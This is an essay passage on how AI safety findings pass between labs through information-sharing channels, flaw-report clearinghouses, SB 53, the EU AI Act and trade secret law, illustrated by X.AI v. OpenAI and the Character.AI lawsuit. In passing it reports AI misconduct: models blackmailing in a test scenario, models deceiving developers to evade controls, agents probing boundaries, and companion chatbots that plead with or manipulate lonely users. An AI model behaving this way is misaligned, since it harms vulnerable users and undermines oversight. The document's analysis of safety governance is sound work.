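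The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing channel can carry material that is too dangerous for a system card. In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no count of findings and no example of a specific fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel.

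The invented finding about a chatbot that pleads with lonely users would probably fall outside the agreement, because the Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow and focuses on the most serious risks to public safety. A small company that makes companion chatbots also would not be a member, although the Forum plans to extend sharing to other leading AI developers.

Outside testers can link labs more informally. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for several developers. Such testers get better with each model they examine, and they bring that skill to the next client even if they aren't allowed to share what they found. Anthropic's reward program for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak without its consent, even after a fix, and OpenAI's program has similar terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave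 argue that these terms make it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows this.

A report can also reach the right company and get no response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request and got only an automated reply.

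Some outside groups see sensitive material from more than one lab. After the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI engaged METR, an independent evaluation organization, and the safety group Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. Anthropic was also in talks to give METR access to all its transcripts for a review. A group that has read both labs' records might spot a common cause that neither lab could see alone, though its agreements with the labs determine how much it can share.

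Government institutes are in a similar position, and they can publish. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the UK institute had seen models from both OpenAI and Anthropic engage in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organizations. A third lab that reads this has good reason to suspect its own models. Labs can also brief governments directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Google has said that it aims to do so if one of its models reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. Google would judge for itself when the risk is serious enough.

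### Proposals for shared flaw reports

In software security, someone who finds a flaw can report it to a coordination center, which contacts all the affected companies and gives them time to fix it before the details become public. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, with a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who report them in good faith, and a way to send each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

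The follow-up, *FLARE-AI*, examined 12 existing reporting systems. Only 3 accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. It found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who finds such a flaw must therefore report it to each company separately, or some may never hear of it.

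Longpre and colleagues built a free tool that sends one flaw report to several developers, databases and security agencies at once, with the reporter choosing who receives it. It has six required questions and adds others only when relevant. Researchers tried early versions with real flaws they had found, but the team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further, with an independent clearinghouse that grades each jailbreak, notifies all the affected labs and publishes statistics on how long fixes take. Labs now grade the flaws in their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to play those flaws down. A common scale would at least let one lab understand another's ratings. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed such a scale for jailbreaks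 in November 2026.

NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations, proposed another exchange in August 2026. It would turn confidential reports of security incidents and near misses into tests and guidance that anyone could use. Near misses are worth collecting. A security specialist quoted by Muncaster points out that when an agent probes a boundary and fails, nobody publishes the attempt, although other companies with similar systems could learn from it.

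All of these schemes are voluntary, and many companies still do not accept this kind of report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws.

### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception that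 appears in a test designed to provoke it, so most red-team findings never trigger a report.

The reports that do reach the state mostly stay within government. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Other labs will instead get an anonymized annual summary, which the state must begin publishing by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

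SB 53 may do more to preserve knowledge inside the lab. Besides protecting employees who report serious risks, it requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A developer can redact trade secrets or dangerous details from its published documents, but must keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from their internal use of their models. The default is every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

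Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their testing and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these obligations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that follow that chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and tests, and keep their records for at least ten years. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious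 harm to someone's health. They need to publish summaries only where this helps assess or reduce the largest risks.

The code also calls for companies to assign responsibility for managing each serious risk. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template that links to the code, has a section for this. If a lab keeps that record up to date, a warning is less likely to be left with no one responsible for it when its team breaks up. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires regulators to pass a finding promptly to other labs.

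### What writing carries and what takes a person

Labs can easily share a reproducible failure in writing, because another lab can run the same prompts on its own model and count how often it fails. This is how the blackmail scenario could work on models from five companies.

A judgment that a product shouldn't be released is much harder to transfer. The conclusion of the invented tester's memo depended on who would use the chatbot, how badly a pleading reply might affect a lonely teenager, and whether the company would notice harm after launch. A second lab has different users and safeguards, so it can't simply adopt that conclusion. It probably won't ever see the memo either, because a company has little to gain from publishing an employee's argument against its own launch. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update before revealing that some testers had found the model slightly "off".

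Labs can publish more of the reasoning behind such judgments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released an internal review and an independent one by METR alongside the report. A researcher at another lab can check which parts of the argument would hold for their own lab's models.

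Someone who ran the original test can adapt its prompts to a new product and answer objections when a lab is deciding whether to launch. Labs that have only the report don't get that help. But that person works for one lab at a time, and any number of labs can use a published test, even after its author has moved on.

Even a written finding often needs someone to push for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get labs to pay attention to their reports, and most researchers have no such contacts.

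## What a departing researcher may take and may say

A safety researcher who joins a new lab could push for a finding there but may not be free to mention it. Trade secret law and contracts with former employers limit what the researcher can bring, while other laws protect some disclosures to officials.

### General skill and trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and California's statute both protect trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Neither lets an employer claim a former employee's "general knowledge, skill, and experience", a phrase from a 2009 California decision quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting “What Not to Do” as a Negative Trade Secret*.

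A red-teamer who has learned to wear down a chatbot over a long conversation may use that skill at the next lab. They usually may not use or disclose unpublished failure rates, even from memory, because courts generally treat a memorized secret like a copied one. Anyone may use what the old lab has published in a system card. Cases are harder when knowledge could count as either a secret or a skill. For example, the old lab could claim that an unpublished rule of thumb about which training rewards make a model clingy is a research result, while the researcher could argue that it is part of their experience.

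Researchers can mostly take their tacit knowledge with them. A growing number of courts require a company to identify its alleged secret with "sufficient particularity", according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, and a company can hardly do that for a skill nobody has managed to write down. A specific safety finding is easier to describe, so it is easier to claim as a trade secret. When xAI sued OpenAI over departing staff, for example, its alleged trade secrets included methods for safety tuning.

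### Knowledge of what failed

Negative know-how is knowledge of what a company tried without success or found to be unsafe. For much of the twentieth century, American law gave it little protection. The standard definition of a trade secret, from 1939, covered information "used in one's business", which left out methods a company had dropped. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979, a model law that California and nearly every other state have adopted, removed that requirement. Its official commentary includes, as an example of protected information, the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) describes the change as a move from exclusion to recognition, but warns that companies often document their failures poorly, which makes this knowledge harder to protect.

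Farella Braun + Martel's *Failures Are Valuable IP* argues for the rule by citing a remark attributed to Thomas Edison, that he had not failed but had found 10,000 ways that won't work. If Edison's assistant joins a competitor, the competitor can skip 10,000 experiments that Edison paid for. AI labs have a similar interest in keeping failed experiments from competitors, because a failed training run can cost as much as a successful one.

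Charles Tait Graves, a trade secret lawyer, set out the main criticism in *The Law of Negative Knowledge* (2007). Someone who knows that a method fails can't choose a method as if they didn't know. A strict rule against using negative know-how would require them to repeat the old employer's mistakes or leave the field. It is also hard to say what counts as using it, since a person can be accused of that merely for doing something different. In 2018, during Waymo's trade secret case against Uber over self-driving cars, Judge William Alsup asked whether an engineer was supposed to get a frontal lobotomy before the next job.

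Ferzacca (2020, *Transforming the Pile of Junk*) adds that the rule limits employees' mobility and undercuts their right to use general skills. He would keep the law as it is and have competitors share their failures through a private network governed by contract. The Frontier Model Forum already has a similar agreement for a narrow set of severe AI risks.

A further objection to secrecy applies when the failure hurts people. Lyndon's *Secrecy and Innovation in Tort Law and Regulation* criticized companies that claim secrecy for their technology's harmful effects, such as pollution, and argued that ordinary trade secret practice is inadequate in regulation. Kapczynski (2022) drew attention to largely forgotten Supreme Court cases in which the justices rejected trade secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know. Both works concern what the public can find out, so they offer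 limited help to a researcher who wants to warn a competitor privately.

The argument for protecting negative know-how seems much weaker for safety findings than for ordinary failures. A rival lab that repeats a training run that merely produces a bad model loses its own money, but if the run produces a manipulative chatbot, the lab's users are harmed too. Without protection, labs might do less of the expensive safety research, or write less of it down, because competitors could get the results for free. But labs also test their products to avoid lawsuits and scandals, and those reasons remain even if a rival learns the results.

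### Non-competes in California and the UK

A non-compete agreement bars a person from working for competitors for a time, which avoids arguments about particular secrets. California has refused to enforce most such agreements since 1872. Since 2024, its law has also barred employers from putting them in contracts or trying to enforce ones that employees signed in other states. An exception for people who sell a business can matter to founders.

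Beck Reed Riden connects this ban to California's rejection of "inevitable disclosure", the theory that someone who takes a similar job at a competitor will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Many other jurisdictions accept the theory, but a California court rejected it in 2002 because it would in effect have turned an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete.

UK courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining competitors for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, while continuing to pay them. Google said it used non-competes selectively. In November 2025, the British government began consulting on limits to these agreements, including a possible ban.

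A year is a long delay for safety knowledge. A red-teamer's findings about a particular model may be obsolete by the time they start the new job, although their judgment about what to test should last longer. They must still keep the old lab's trade secrets confidential after the non-compete expires, so a researcher in London can face both restrictions, while one in San Francisco usually faces only the duty of confidentiality.

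### X.AI v. OpenAI

The most informative court rulings so far on researchers moving between AI labs come from xAI's suit against OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, nearly all of them for OpenAI. xAI sued one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, in August and OpenAI in September. Its complaint against Li, xAI (2025), includes claims of breach of contract, fraud and violating a California computer-access law. That case is separate from the OpenAI suit, and a company can sue a former employee even if it has no claim against the new employer.

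xAI alleged that Li uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that a second engineer copied source code to his own device the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer. OpenAI replied that this engineer had deleted the material before he started work, and that it had withdrawn Li's offer. The allegations about the other six were weaker. Two had kept work chats on their personal devices, one had tried and failed to open an internal document, and xAI did not accuse two others of taking anything.

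Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, but let xAI try again. Because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she assumed that xAI's factual allegations were true and did not decide whether anyone stole anything. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI did not point to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time". Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that she thought xAI might have claims against "a couple" of those employees, who were not defendants.

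Lin had explained the legal reasoning before the hearing, in the *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). OpenAI could be directly liable if it acquired, disclosed or used the secrets itself, or if it encouraged the employees to take them. It could also be liable for its employees' conduct, but only if they used the secrets in their work for OpenAI and at least partly for its benefit. Such use would count even if OpenAI had forbidden it. If the theft alone were enough, she wrote, a company could be sued whenever a new hire had secretly taken files from a previous employer.

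Li had never started work at OpenAI, so he could not have used xAI's confidential information there. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI had helped to bring this about by obtaining a temporary order that barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had that information. Although the order protected xAI's secrets, it also weakened the company's case against OpenAI.

xAI asked for six months to gather more evidence. Lin refused, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported, because xAI should have investigated before it sued. Its new complaint, filed in March, focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave during his interviews. xAI said that OpenAI usually asks engineers to present a past project and must have known that Li's would cover xAI's training techniques. It also described Li's slides. Some allegedly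 gave details of its training recipes, while others covered the sources of problems in training and problems found in xAI's own model. The last two are negative know-how, the kind of material a safety researcher would most want to share.

On June 15 Lin dismissed the case without another chance to amend the complaint. She called questions about a candidate's previous work "a routine part of the hiring process" in her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). She concluded that asking such questions did not amount to encouraging theft, and that nothing in the complaint suggested OpenAI had asked for xAI's proprietary methods.

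xAI also had not shown that the interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. The slides were allegedly marked "confidential", but xAI did not say that Li had displayed them or read the label aloud. The interviewers could also have taken the word to refer to Li's agreement to keep the recruitment private. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company allegedly received a report marked with the name of its owner, Genentech, and the words "Internal Only", and was told not to show it to others.

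She added that OpenAI would not have been liable even if its interviewers had recognized the secrets, because the complaint alleged only that they had heard them. Under the federal statute, a company "acquires" a secret by taking active steps to get it.

### What the ruling permits and what it leaves open

Under Lin's reasoning, a lab can ask a recruit to present an earlier project, including its technical side. An interviewer could presumably ask a safety researcher how they test for manipulation. Asking for another lab's unpublished failure rates would be much riskier because it would look like an active attempt to get a secret, and using the answer would be riskier still.

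The ruling may also discourage labs from asking where a recruit's information came from, since a lab that finds out loses the defense that it didn't know. A cautious lab will tell recruits to bring nothing from their old employer, and that instruction can stop a recruit from passing on a safety warning as easily as a stolen file.

xAI has appealed. In August, MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reported that xAI had argued in its opening brief that the decision gave "a roadmap for bad actors to evade liability". OpenAI asked for $1 million in legal fees and accused xAI of suing in bad faith, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Because Lin dismissed the case early, she did not decide whether the material on the slides was secret, whether knowledge of problems in training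 can be a trade secret, or whether anything from xAI ended up in an OpenAI model.

In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware chief and a former iPhone engineer, alleging a scheme to obtain secrets about future devices. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is legal in California, but that using confidential documents they took would be a problem for OpenAI.

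At a hearing in October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He had also ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the alleged theft faster. xAI never got the chance to demand such evidence from OpenAI in its own case. OpenAI denies Apple's claims and alleges that a former employee who returned to Apple sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's plans to Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence for this. The trial is due in July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

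### Proving that a lab used a secret in a model

If a salesperson takes a customer list to a competitor, the old employer may soon hear about it from customers the competitor has called. An AI lab gets no such signal when a rival trains a model with the lab's methods. Even the rival's engineers may not know which part of the training produced a particular ability.

Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for indirect evidence, as courts have done with other complex software. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware technology of taking its source code to a startup. The startup publicly demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of them left, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The startup had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. The court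 accepted this as enough for a preliminary injunction.

In another case, Autodesk pointed out that a competitor's software had the same odd bugs as its own. Patent applications can provide similar clues if they cover the same subject as the missing information. But AI labs often release more capable models, and independent research can explain a sudden improvement as well as theft can.

Negative know-how is even harder to trace, because a lab uses it by leaving something out. If a recruit warns that a certain reward makes a chatbot manipulative and the lab drops the reward, the finished model contains no trace of the warning. The lab's research log might, if it records a plan for the training run, a meeting with the recruit and then a cancellation with no test in between. The recruit's former lab would have to survive a motion to dismiss before it could demand that log.

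A former employee's secret help with safety is therefore unlikely to lead to a successful lawsuit, but neither the employee nor the new lab can be sure of that beforehand.

### Criticizing a former employer

A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone to criticize a company, even with public facts. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign one that lasted for life and barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to give up equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

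Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return. They still had to protect OpenAI's confidential information. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

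OpenAI's non-disparagement terms were written to bind former staff, and they could have covered criticism made to another lab as well as to a newspaper. OpenAI then released most people from these terms. A former employee who had been released could tell a new colleague that OpenAI had neglected safety, but still could not cite a confidential test result as evidence.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal activity, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against risk-related criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They also asked companies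 to let staff criticize them openly, as long as the staff protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The letter explicitly covers former staff. Its principles don't include a right to warn another lab in confidence, although a rival could read a public warning. The letter has no legal force unless a company adopts those principles.

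### Reporting to officials and courts

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, under which xAI sued OpenAI, contains an immunity for whistleblowers. A person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which the public cannot read. A company that leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreement with an employee can lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if it later sues that employee.

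The immunity applies to any individual, including former staff, but it doesn't cover telling another lab or a journalist. It also requires a suspected violation of law, which is a serious limit in AI safety because a training method can harm people without clearly breaking any law. The text mentions only trade secret law, so someone who relies on it should ask a lawyer about the risk of being sued for breach of contract.

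California's SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if they don't suspect a violation. It also protects those who report that the developer has violated SB 53 itself. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

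These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor hired for a few weeks of red-teaming appears to fall outside them. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law does not mention former employees or cover disclosures to another lab. Under an older California statute, however, a new employer may not punish someone for having lawfully reported a violation at an earlier job.

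A broader proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is still before Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would cover reports to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or someone with authority inside their own company, but not disclosures to a competing lab. Anyone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer could not use a contract to waive these rights.

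### A former tester wants to warn the new lab

Suppose the invented company with the companion chatbot had trained it with a reward for keeping users in conversation. The chatbot pleaded with users or discouraged them from seeing friends in 5 of 200 test conversations before this training and in 40 afterward. The tester who found this now works at a California lab that plans to use a similar reward for its own companion chatbot. The tester wants to tell the new manager what happened.

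**Trade secret law** lets the tester give part of the warning. Researchers have publicly discussed the danger that training a model to please or keep users will make it manipulative, so the tester can raise it and explain how to test for it. The exact reward formula, the transcripts and the figures of 5 and 40 are probably the old company's trade secrets if it took reasonable steps to protect them. The statement "they tried this and it went badly" is negative know-how, which may also be protected. The tester's confidentiality agreement might forbid that statement even if trade secret law does not.

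A **non-compete** would not stop the tester from taking the job in California. In London, one might keep the tester away for up to a year, by which time the new chatbot could have launched.

Under the reasoning in *X.AI v. OpenAI*, the manager can ask about the tester's earlier work. But Li never started at OpenAI, and this tester already works for the new lab. If the tester uses the old company's secret to improve the new lab's chatbot, the new lab may be liable, even if it had told staff to leave such information behind. If the tester brings slides with the old company's name and "confidential" on every page, the lab will also find it hard to argue that it had no reason to know the information was secret. Its lawyers may therefore prefer that the tester say nothing about the old results.

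A non-disparagement agreement could forbid the tester from saying even that the old company's chatbot harmed people. If the old company had released its former staff from such terms, as OpenAI did, the tester could say so but would still have to withhold the figures. The Right to Warn principles would support a public warning if the old company had adopted them, but not a private disclosure to a competitor.

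The **immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act** does not cover a conversation with the manager. The tester could show the figures in confidence to a lawyer or a state official if the purpose was to report a suspected violation, such as a breach of consumer protection law. Giving them to the new lab's lawyers to help the lab train a better chatbot would not qualify.

**SB 53** does not help much either. The tester has left the old company, which may be too small for the law to cover, and harm to individual lonely users would probably not count as a catastrophic risk. If the new lab is a covered developer and its own plan did create such a risk, the law could protect the tester from punishment there for warning the manager, but it would not protect them from a lawsuit by the old company. The **federal bill** would come closer to covering the tester, because it includes former employees and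 dangers to public health, but it too would direct the tester to officials rather than to the new lab.

The tester's safest course is to propose an experiment. The lab could train a small version of its chatbot with and without the reward, run 200 long conversations with each, and count how often it pleads. Trade secret law allows a company to discover for itself what a competitor already knows. The old company might argue that the tester used its negative know-how in choosing the experiment, but that would be hard to prove because a competent red-teamer might well suggest the same test for any companion product. The tester could also ask the old company for permission to share the result. Keeping the old company's figures confidential may also matter later, because a duty of confidence can affect whether the law treats the new lab as knowing them.

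The experiment takes time and computing power that a frank conversation would have saved. If the manager refuses to provide them, the tester can still argue from general principles but cannot lawfully share the numbers most likely to persuade the manager.

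## From Google to Character.AI: what happened to the warnings

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Unlike the invented tester, they did not have to persuade a manager, and many of the warnings about chatbots like theirs were public. Their case is a good test of what happens to safety knowledge when the people who hold it also make the decisions.

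Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI's chatbots, and that October she sued the company, its founders and Google. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025) presents her account to a Senate subcommittee and attaches court filings from both sides. The facts are disputed, and those in the filings carry different weight. A pleaded fact is one side's allegation, which the other may deny. A reported fact comes from journalists, who often rely on unnamed people. An admitted fact comes from the person or company it concerns, whether in a paper, an interview or a court filing.

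### Meena, LaMDA and Google's refusals

De Freitas, then an engineer at YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project in about 2018, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. He wanted it to imitate human conversation more closely than any earlier chatbot, and Google revealed the result, Meena, in January 2020. He is the first author of the paper on Meena, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), listed as Daniel Adiwardana, which is another part of his full name. To measure how human Meena seemed, the team asked judges whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the percentages of replies that met each criterion. Meena scored 79 percent, compared with 86 percent for people.

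That same month, De Freitas publicly explained why Google was keeping Meena to itself. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) said that Google was not releasing a demo to outsiders because it was difficult to make the model safe and unbiased. De Freitas was writing on his employer's blog, though, and may have disagreed with the decision. The post also suggested using such chatbots as interactive characters from films and video games, which is close to what Character.AI later offered.

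Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. The largest version had 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 50 times as many as Meena. It learned from 1.56 trillion words, compared with Meena's 40 billion.

Because of this history, journalists say Google refused to release Meena, while Garcia's lawyers say it refused to release LaMDA. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told reporters that Google's leaders had rejected even a limited release of Meena because it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Garcia alleges that the two researchers asked to release LaMDA in 2021 and that Google refused on the same grounds.

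Both accounts can be true. Unnamed people told reporters that executives several times refused the pair's requests to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, add it to Google Assistant, and release a public demo. Google did run experiments with Assistant, and in May 2021 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two recorded conversations with LaMDA at a conference. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company had reviewed the chatbot many times and barred wider releases for various reasons. One was probably reputation, since people familiar with the company said executives feared a public demo could damage its name and its advertising business.

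The refusals reportedly frustrated both researchers. Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it, according to the same press account. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November. Shazeer later said in an interview that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Character.AI opened to the public on the web about a year after its founding. Users could create their own chatbots or talk to ones that played well-known figures such as Socrates or stock types such as psychologists.

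### The warnings and where they were held

When the founders left, warnings about chatbots like LaMDA existed in published papers, in Google's internal files and in the founders' own memories.

The clearest published warning came from a group that included Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google AI ethics team until December 2020. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) explained why people see meaning in a language model's output. When people read a message from a stranger, they form a rough picture of who wrote it and what the writer meant. They do the same with a model's text, even though, according to the paper, the model has no intention behind its words. This illusion grows stronger as the text becomes more fluent.

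In a sworn statement for Garcia's lawsuit, Gebru quoted the paper's final paragraph, which warned that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", and called it a warning to her peers at Google. The paragraph addresses the whole field, so it does not prove that Shazeer or De Freitas read it. But the paper caused a public dispute at their own company. Gebru says that Google fired her after she refused to take her name off the paper, while Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. By her count, almost 2,700 Google employees protested. Shazeer and De Freitas were two of the company's leading chatbot researchers, so it would be surprising if they had missed the dispute.

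In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) gave a similar warning about their own system. They wrote that people tend to treat humanlike systems as human even when they know they are talking to a machine, and may confide in a chatbot that seems to confide in them. They listed LaMDA's potential to exploit users' trust or manipulate them as a topic for future research. They also admitted that their safety score could not detect slow harms, such as a user "developing a dependency relation". On this point they cited a 1976 book by Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was alarmed when people confided in it.

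Testers held conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges with LaMDA, and other workers then checked each reply against a list of rules. The score would miss dependence, because a user might take weeks to become dependent on a chatbot and every reply along the way could pass. Also, the age groups in the paper's survey of testers began at 18, so the results offered little information about how a child would respond.

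The LaMDA paper came out in January 2022, about two months after the founders left Google. It lists both among its 60 authors and notes that they did the work at Google. But it cites research from December 2021, so their colleagues must have finished at least part of the text without them. Their authorship is good evidence that they had access to these concerns, but weaker evidence that they wrote or agreed with every passage.

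One of the December papers, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, came from a team led by researchers at DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned that people who see a chatbot as human may rely on it too much or use it unsafely, and they named companionship as a possible use. The founders couldn't have taken this paper with them from Google, but they could have read it long before they opened Character.AI to the public.

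Google's internal files presumably contain the reviews behind each refusal, but the company has not published them. Some employees had reportedly worried about chatbots since 2016, when users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into expressing support for Hitler. Garcia alleges that Google employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. But the passage her lawyers quote in support comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, so it is evidence of the published warning, not of a separate internal one.

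The founders' own experience is the hardest to document. They had worked on the chatbot for years and Google had turned them down, so they presumably knew the objections well. Garcia's lawyers questioned Shazeer under oath in 2025. They say he had recognized the risks of open-ended chatbots while at Google, but the key words are redacted in the public copy of their filing, so outsiders cannot check how much he admitted.

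### What Character.AI did with each warning

Character.AI made humanlike conversation its product. Garcia alleges in her complaint that the characters stuttered, wrote sounds such as "Uhm", showed the three dots that normally mean someone is typing, and often insisted they were real people. She also alleges that one character her son talked to presented itself as a licensed therapist.

The New York Times reported in October 2024 that a message above each chat reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. Such a notice helps people who are unsure whether they are talking to a machine, but it does much less for those who know they are and become attached anyway, which is the problem Thoppilan and colleagues had described.

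The founders also had a recent public example. In June 2022, months before Character.AI opened, Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that he believed LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organization and knew what kind of system he was talking to. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, her co-author on the earlier paper, wrote in the Washington Post that they had warned about this. Lemoine said the controversy he caused inside Google had already led the company to drop a plan to release a version of LaMDA that May. Google said his concerns had no merit.

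Dependence should have become a more pressing concern as Character.AI grew. By 2023 it had nearly two million daily users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it, according to a filing by Garcia's lawyers. A company that knew standard safety tests could miss dependence would want to investigate such long sessions, though they may simply mean that people enjoyed the product. Garcia alleges that her son became addicted within a couple of months. No public document shows that Character.AI measured dependence in this period, though some of the blacked-out passages might discuss it.

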